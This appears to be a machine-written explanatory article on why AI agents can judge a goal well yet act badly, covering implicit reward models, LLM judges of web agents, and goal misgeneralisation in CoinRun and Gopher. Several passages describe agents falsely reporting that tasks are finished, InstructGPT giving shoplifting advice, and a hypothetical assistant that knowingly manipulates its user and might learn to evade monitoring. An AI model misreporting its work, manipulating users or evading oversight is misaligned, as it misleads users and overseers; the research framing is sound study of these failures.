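- They replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. A judge has to know that reference summary to apply the score, and a model that knew it could simply copy it out. The advantage disappeared.

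They also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the longer route barely helped, so extra practice doesn't seem to be the explanation.

The two-word test is less conclusive than it looks, because summaries that short may leave little room for any method to improve them. The ROUGE-L result doesn't have this problem, since further direct training still raised the score slightly. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they considered.

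### Two judges built from the same model

How a judge computes its score also affects how well it generalises. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of judge that start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons.

An *explicit* reward model adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of the question and answer into a score. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer. Its score depends on how much more likely training has made the answer:

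r(x, y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the question, y is the answer, π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a fixed positive number. DPO trains this reward model without computing it separately, so the policy and the judge are the same network.

An implicit reward model can recognise a good answer before it has learned to write one. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to two in a billion, and lowers that of an incorrect answer from 1% to 0.5%. With β = 1, the correct answer scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the incorrect one −0.69. The model ranks them correctly, but it would write the correct answer only about once in 500 million attempts.

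Razin and colleagues showed this experimentally with *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. They are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. But the implicit model never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

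It did poorly when the wording changed. In another experiment, the models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. The researchers then tested them on paraphrases of those answers.

| Answers, with new statements | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | 100% | 1.9% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward model was almost always wrong about the paraphrases. Training it to favour an answer makes the particular words in that answer more likely. This can make alternatives in the same place less likely, including words with the same meaning. The explicit reward model works from internal representations, which tend to be similar for answers that mean the same thing.

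The results were less extreme with ordinary training data and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Explicit reward models still did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. But when the subject changed, for example from general chat to maths or code, implicit reward models did as well or better. How well a judge generalises can therefore differ between new wording and new subjects, even when the training data and starting model are the same.

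These results also challenge part of Swamy and colleagues' argument. They found that implicit reward models, which judge using a policy's own probabilities, were less accurate than explicit ones, and attributed this to the difficulty of learning something as complex as a policy. Razin and colleagues argue that an implicit reward model doesn't need to learn to write, and attribute its lower accuracy to its sensitivity to wording. Their theorem shows that such a model can judge well without writing well. It doesn't rule out that learning to judge this way takes more data, so both explanations might be partly right.

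### When production outruns judgement

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that language models, compared with people, are often better at producing text than at understanding it. A person who can write an expert summary can nearly always pick out a good one, but the paper hypothesises that a model which writes as well as a person will be noticeably worse than that person at recognising such writing or answering questions about it.

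Its experiments compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarising and common-sense reasoning. Each task came in two forms. In one, the model wrote an answer and people judged whether it was correct. In the other, the model had to choose the correct answer from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on seven of those ten, both models did.

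When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it chose correctly every time if the other summaries were on unrelated topics, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases. A judge tested only on obvious failures could therefore score very well and still be useless for judging a policy that makes subtle mistakes.

The models also made mistakes when asked about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, but then answered that they had sketched only one.

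This doesn't contradict the studies that found a generation-verification gap, because *The Generative AI Paradox* compares models with people, while those studies compare a model's judging with its own writing. A model could write correct answers 90% of the time and recognise them 92% of the time, while people managed 85% and 98%. The model would judge slightly better than it writes and still fit the paradox. In the paper's image experiments, models were more accurate at choosing the right picture than at generating one, but still worse than people at choosing. However, separate models did the generating and the choosing.

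A model that writes a summary also has an advantage over one that judges summaries, and this advantage has little to do with understanding. The writer can produce any of many acceptable summaries and avoid details it is unsure of, while the judge has to deal with whatever details the options contain.

### Did the agent finish the task?

Judging becomes harder when a language model acts over many steps. For example, a user might ask it to find an advertisement for a particular phone and post an offer as a comment. The judge then has to work out from a record of pages and clicks whether the model did so.

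*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts at web tasks by agents built on four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experts watched each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. When a second expert checked a sample, the two agreed 89.3% of the time, so even the experts' decisions are somewhat uncertain. The researchers then checked language model judges, and the programmed rules that web benchmarks normally use, against the experts' decisions. The table shows some of the results.

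| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| NNetNav (an earlier judge, using Llama models) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |

None of the language model judges that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. That share would probably be higher for a weaker agent, which fails more often.

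The rules erred in the opposite direction and missed 44% of the successes. A rule might, for instance, look for one particular advertisement and reject an agent that found another suitable one. Dividing a judge's recall by its precision gives the number of successes it would report for each real one. The rules would report about 67 successes for every 100 real ones (0.559/0.838), while GPT-4o would report 119. Switching from the rules to GPT-4o could therefore make an agent's success rate appear to rise by more than three-quarters, even if the agent hadn't changed.

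Accuracy depended heavily on the type of task. GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on basic tasks in office software, but 63.0% on longer tasks in the same software, which require planning and several subtasks.

The judges were far worse at noticing side effects, such as buying things the user hadn't asked for. When GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

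When GPT-4o mini judged the agent without any view of the final web page, its F1 was 66.7%. Adding a text description of the page raised this only to 71.7%. Without the description, the judge presumably relied on the record of the agent's actions and reasoning, so it may accept the agent's account when the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished.

An agent's rate of false completion reports can mean either the share of its completion reports that are false or the share of its failures that it reports as successes. The two rates can be very different. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports success has a false report rate of 10% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

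If an accepted stop counts as a report of arrival, 3 of the 21 reports in the 50 navigation episodes from *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* were false (14%), and 3 of the 24 failures were reported as arrivals (12.5%). Both rates might be higher without the workflow's checks.

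## What does the gap reveal about an agent?

Several faults can cause a difference between how well an agent acts and how well it judges. A robot that recognises a full glass but never fills one might be clumsy, or it might have learned to do something else with glasses. Practice would probably help if the robot is clumsy, but if it has learned the wrong goal, practice might only make it better at pursuing that goal.

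### Acting wrongly but judging rightly

If the learned reward function R is accurate on the agent's own attempts and the policy still fails, the policy probably lacks skill, exploration or knowledge of the dynamics. IMAGINE's agent brought food to plants because nothing in its training had favoured water.

But the policy may also lack information, for example because the cup is in another room, or it may have learned to pursue a different goal. R might also be worse than it looks if the test contained only obvious failures.

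Watching the attempts often narrows this down. A robot that reaches for the cup and drops it has a different problem from one that competently washes a plate instead. The experimenter can then let the policy practise with R and measure how quickly it improves, if at all. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning from scratch. By that standard, an agent that needs only a few attempts to switch from food to water already had most of the skill.

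If practice doesn't help, a substitution test can show whether the learner is the problem. If it is, demonstrations or rewards for partial progress are sensible remedies. If it isn't, R may be less sound than it seemed, or the goal may be impossible in that setting.

### Acting rightly but judging wrongly

Here, success probably looks unlike the successes R was trained on, as it would with a mushroom that changes colour instead of growing. R may also lack the information it needs to detect success, or its F1 may be low only because the test data contain few successes. The policy may also succeed by accident. For example, a robot that sweeps everything off the table will achieve "remove the cup" without having learned anything about cups.

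The experimenter can separate these explanations by giving R examples of success from another source and changing one detail at a time. If R rejects a success only when the background is unfamiliar, it needs more varied examples. If adding a second camera corrects the error, R needed better input.

Further practice with R is the wrong remedy, and it could even replace the successes with failures that R accepts.

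### Wrong on both

When the policy and R both fail, it suggests that the agent doesn't understand the goal, or that a component they share is faulty. In IMAGINE, the unfamiliar word "flower" probably disrupted the language encoder that the policy and R both use. But the two failures can also have unrelated causes. For example, a robot might be unable to close a jar, and its camera might be too blurred to show whether the jar is closed.

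One test is to present the goal in another form, such as a picture of the finished state (if the agent accepts pictures as goals). If both the policy and R recover, the language was the problem. A second test is to retrain the policy and R with separate encoders.

Colas and colleagues suggest that future work might detect such goals in advance by training several reward functions and checking whether they agree about a goal. The functions should mostly agree if the goal's meaning follows from familiar goals, and may disagree if the sentence is meaningless. The same check might flag an unknown word. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the functions could make the same mistake.

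The remedy has to come from outside the agent. A few labelled pictures of flowers would help more than any amount of practice.

### Right on both

An agent that does well at both may still have learned the wrong thing if the test is too much like the training. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

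On such levels, a policy that just runs right will reach the coin, and a reward function that detects only the wall will label every episode correctly. Both could get perfect scores without having learned anything about coins, so the experimenter has to move the coin to find out whether they have.

### A humanoid and a blue box

*Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) presents a system that makes this kind of diagnosis easier because it chooses a goal state before it acts. The agent is a simulated humanoid in an environment with a small blue cube. Its 256 written tasks include "doing a plank" and "holding a blue box with its arms".

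A *configuration*, q, is a list of 31 numbers that describes the humanoid's pose and the position of the cube. A vision-language model converts the written task x, and pictures of the configuration from three angles, into vectors of length 1. The score is the average dot product:

score(q, x) = ⅓ × Σ image(q, view k) · text(x)

The system finds high-scoring configurations among 2.5 million stored ones and can adjust them to raise the score further. It then gives the best one to a goal-conditioned policy, which has 100 steps to reach it. That policy never receives the sentence. It trained only on reaching configurations, with a reward for getting closer to them.

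An experimenter can therefore check the chosen configuration against the sentence before the humanoid moves. The judge is at fault if the two don't match, and the controller is at fault if they match but the humanoid never reaches the configuration.

Cachet and colleagues examined the ten tasks where the chosen configuration scored furthest below the best score the humanoid reached. The last column is an interpretation of their descriptions.

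| Tasks | Chosen configuration | What the humanoid did | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plank and two other floor poses | Correct pose, with the cube out of view | Took roughly the correct pose, with the cube still in view | The score fell because of an irrelevant cube |
| Two tasks that involved the horizon | Floating in mid-air, as if the horizon were a seat or a bed | Jumped towards the pose but could not match it precisely | The judge chose a bad goal |
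| Lifting an imaginary weight, drawing an imaginary bow | The cube apparently served as the weight or the quiver | Did not reach it | The judge chose a needlessly hard goal |
| Two tasks in which the cube got in the way | Humanoid behind the cube | Lay down in front of the cube and could not get behind it in time | The controller moved in the wrong order |
| Holding the blue box | Holding the cube | Did not hold it | The controller lacked the skill |

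The last row is the clearest case of an agent that can judge a task but not perform it. Cachet and colleagues suspect that the controller tended to ignore the cube's height because few training episodes involved raising it. They also trained a separate agent for each task, using a fast approximation of the vision-language model's score as the reward. These agents explored each task more and learned to lift the cube. The reward was evidently good enough for learning to lift, which points to exploration as the problem.

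The size of the drop doesn't indicate which kind of fault occurred. The score fell by about 0.049 for the plank, which the humanoid more or less achieved, and by 0.045 for holding the box, which it didn't manage. The scores also have no obvious pass mark. Photographs of real people in a yoga pose scored below 0.62 for a correct description, although the theoretical maximum is 1.

Sorting tasks by this drop also hides one kind of failure. If the judge chooses the wrong configuration and the humanoid reaches it easily, the score stays high and the task never appears on the list. Finding such cases requires comparing each chosen configuration with its sentence.

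Some errors in choosing a configuration were easy to reduce. With only a front view, the system chose a configuration for "holding a blue box" in which the humanoid and the cube looked close together but were far apart. Scoring three views reduced the problem.

### Does good judgement show understanding?

A high F1 in judging whether a goal has been achieved is evidence that some part of the agent can distinguish success from the kinds of failure in the test. This is a narrower claim than saying that the agent understands the goal.

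R may be using a shortcut. Suppose the goal is to stand with the left hand in the air, and the test contains 50 pictures of a raised left hand and 50 with both hands down. A function that detects *any* raised hand would get an F1 of 1. If the test also included 50 pictures of a raised right hand, the function's precision would fall to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.67.

Cachet and colleagues' vision-language model has almost exactly this fault. They moved the humanoid gradually from a raised right hand to a raised left hand and scored each pose against both descriptions. The two scores rose and fell together. The model's vectors for the two descriptions were nearly identical, with a dot product of 0.9978.

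Experimenters can look for shortcuts with pairs of scenes that differ only in the detail that matters. Passing such tests rules out only the shortcuts tested. Training an agent on the reward is another check, because a faulty reward tends to produce the corresponding mistake. A humanoid that practised raising its left hand with this model might well learn to raise either hand. Simple cues aren't always shortcuts. In Playground, a change in size is exactly what "grow" means, so a reward function that relies on it is using the right criterion.

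A different objection is that the policy may never use R when it acts. IMAGINE and AGILE use their reward functions during training, but at test time their policies choose actions without them. R might then classify an attempt as a failure without affecting what the agent does next. Saying that the agent knows it has failed would be misleading, because that knowledge is only in R.

However, a designer can connect R to the policy. R could be used to determine when the agent stops or which of several plans it tries, or to supply rewards for practice, as it was when IMAGINE's agent learned to water plants. So R's accuracy is better evidence of what an agent could learn than of what it will do now.

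Shared components also make the two scores dependent, so success on both, or failure on both, is weaker evidence than it would be from separate networks.

However, a shared encoder can make a *disagreement* more informative. If R judges "grow red tree" correctly but the policy fails at it, the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify the goal, so missing information can't explain the policy's failure. The information might still be in a form that is easier for R to use than for the policy, especially in IMAGINE, where only R's training shapes the encoder. Retraining the policy with its own encoder would test this.

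### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places in CoinRun and found that their agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout training, but it was the same whether the agent was trying to get the coin or just going right.

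The success rate can't separate this from incompetence. Two agents might each play ten levels with the coin in a new place. One falls into a pit in nine levels and gets the coin in the tenth. The other crosses all ten levels safely but happens to touch the coin in only one. Both have a success rate of 10%, although the first needs to learn to jump over pits and the second needs to learn to seek the coin.

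Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test that separates the two by their behaviour. It compares two explanations of a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The sum for p_agent runs over reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing, and the sum for p_device runs over policies d that aren't directed at any goal. In both, η is the prior probability of each R or d. The agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward but p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

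In a small grid, one policy kept going to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was goal-directed, the same as for a policy that found the new location. A third policy, which had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else, received only 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a sensible list of possible goals.

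Even when this test works, it doesn't show whether any part of the agent can recognise the mistake. A learned reward function could recognise it. The CoinRun agents had none, but suppose someone trained one and gave it two states, one where the agent is touching a coin in the middle of a level and one where it is at the end wall without a coin.

| | R accepts only the coin | R accepts only the wall |
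|---|---|---|
| **Agent falls into pits** | It lacks skill, and practice with R could help | Practice would teach it to reach the wall |
| **Agent runs to the wall** | The policy has the wrong goal, and practice with R could correct it | The policy and R share the wrong goal, and practice would reinforce it |

If R trained only on the original levels, it could easily end up in the right-hand column, because the coin and the wall always appeared together in those levels. A gap between policy and reward generalisation is a good sign here because it means the agent has a source of correction, while agreement between the two could be a bad sign.

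The more reliable remedy is training data in which the coin isn't always next to the wall. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved goal generalisation. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun, but they warn that developers can't anticipate every kind of variety that will matter later.

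Another option is to ask a person to resolve the ambiguity. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent keeps learning in the new levels without reward. It forms two candidate reward functions, and a person can pick the right one by looking at an image for each. More generally, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every function that fits the training data and asking a person when the functions disagree. This could make the agent too cautious if it has to wait for all of them to agree.

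Sometimes the intended goal is unclear from the training data. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape. Training a reward function on the same mazes would not settle which one mattered.

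None of this shows how common goal misgeneralisation is. Shah and colleagues point out that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it.

### What the actor and the critic learned

Langosco and colleagues also compared the CoinRun agent's policy, or *actor*, with its critic, the value function that the actor learns from. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. It gave much higher values to images from near the end of a level, and the coin made no detectable difference.

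They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

The actor may have had no reason to learn where to stop, because moving right was always correct until it touched the coin, which ended the training episode.

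Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing acting and judging inside one agent. But the critic is a value function, not a learned reward function, and in training a wall did mean that a reward was close. A reward function trained on the same episodes would only have had to recognise when the agent touched the coin, and might have learned something different. The experiment does show that two components can learn different goals from the same experience. Langosco and colleagues add that the actor could therefore go wrong even if the critic had learned the true values.

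### When the agent ignores a correct verdict

An agent can fail even when it receives accurate feedback on its own behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. It receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and its input includes these past rewards and penalties. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, which it learned to follow.

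At test time, the researchers replaced the agent's partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent could have noticed the penalties and started exploring for itself, but it kept following the partner and did far worse than a random policy. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could still navigate only in that case.

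The agent did not need a reward function to discover its mistake, because its input already included the correct evaluation. But in training the partner was always right, so the agent probably had little reason to learn what to do when following the partner led to penalties. Connecting an accurate R to a policy may therefore not be enough. The policy also has to practise in situations where R's output should change its behaviour. Shah and colleagues report a similar remedy for this agent, which is to train it with a wider range of partners.

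### Knowing without doing in language models

Language models can also be capable of a task and still do something else. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which it had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. Gopher handled one or three unknowns well. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked the user what 6 was, then correctly answered 8.

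Gopher's instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables, but it appears to have learned from the examples that it should always ask at least one question. Unlike Razin and colleagues' model, which never produced a Hamiltonian cycle, Gopher could clearly do the sum, but it asked a question first.

Shah and colleagues did not test whether Gopher would have classified its question as unnecessary. If so, it failed to act on that classification; otherwise, the examples had distorted its representation of the task as well as its behaviour. A yes-or-no question about the finished dialogue could help to distinguish these cases, although a correct answer wouldn't show that the model had made the same classification before it acted.

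A judge's verdict could also help with a case that Shah and colleagues leave open. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a shop. The policy might have generalised wrongly from harmless questions, on which informative answers were always good. But OpenAI told the people who compared answers in training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred this answer too.

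Scoring the answer with the reward model from training would be a useful test. If the answer scored lower than a refusal, the policy was failing by the standard it had trained on. If it scored higher, the policy was doing what its training rewarded, and more training on the same reward model would not help. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy, so the result might be unclear.

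The same distinction applies to an agent that falsely reports that it has finished a task. It may have misjudged the result, or judged it correctly and reported something else. The report alone can't show which, so the experimenter needs a separate measure of the agent's judgement.

Shah and colleagues expect the worst cases to be those in which a model knows its behaviour isn't what people want and hides this. Their example is an imaginary scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user called Alice. Later, it knows she prefers video calls but tries to talk her into a restaurant anyway.

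In such a case, developers could use the gap between judging and acting. Shah and colleagues suggest having one model evaluate another, ideally with the same weights or access to the same internal activity. If the knowledge is there, the evaluator may be able to reveal it, and training could then penalise the behaviour. They also suggest looking for that knowledge directly in the model's internal computation, but warn that training might then produce a model that evades these methods too.
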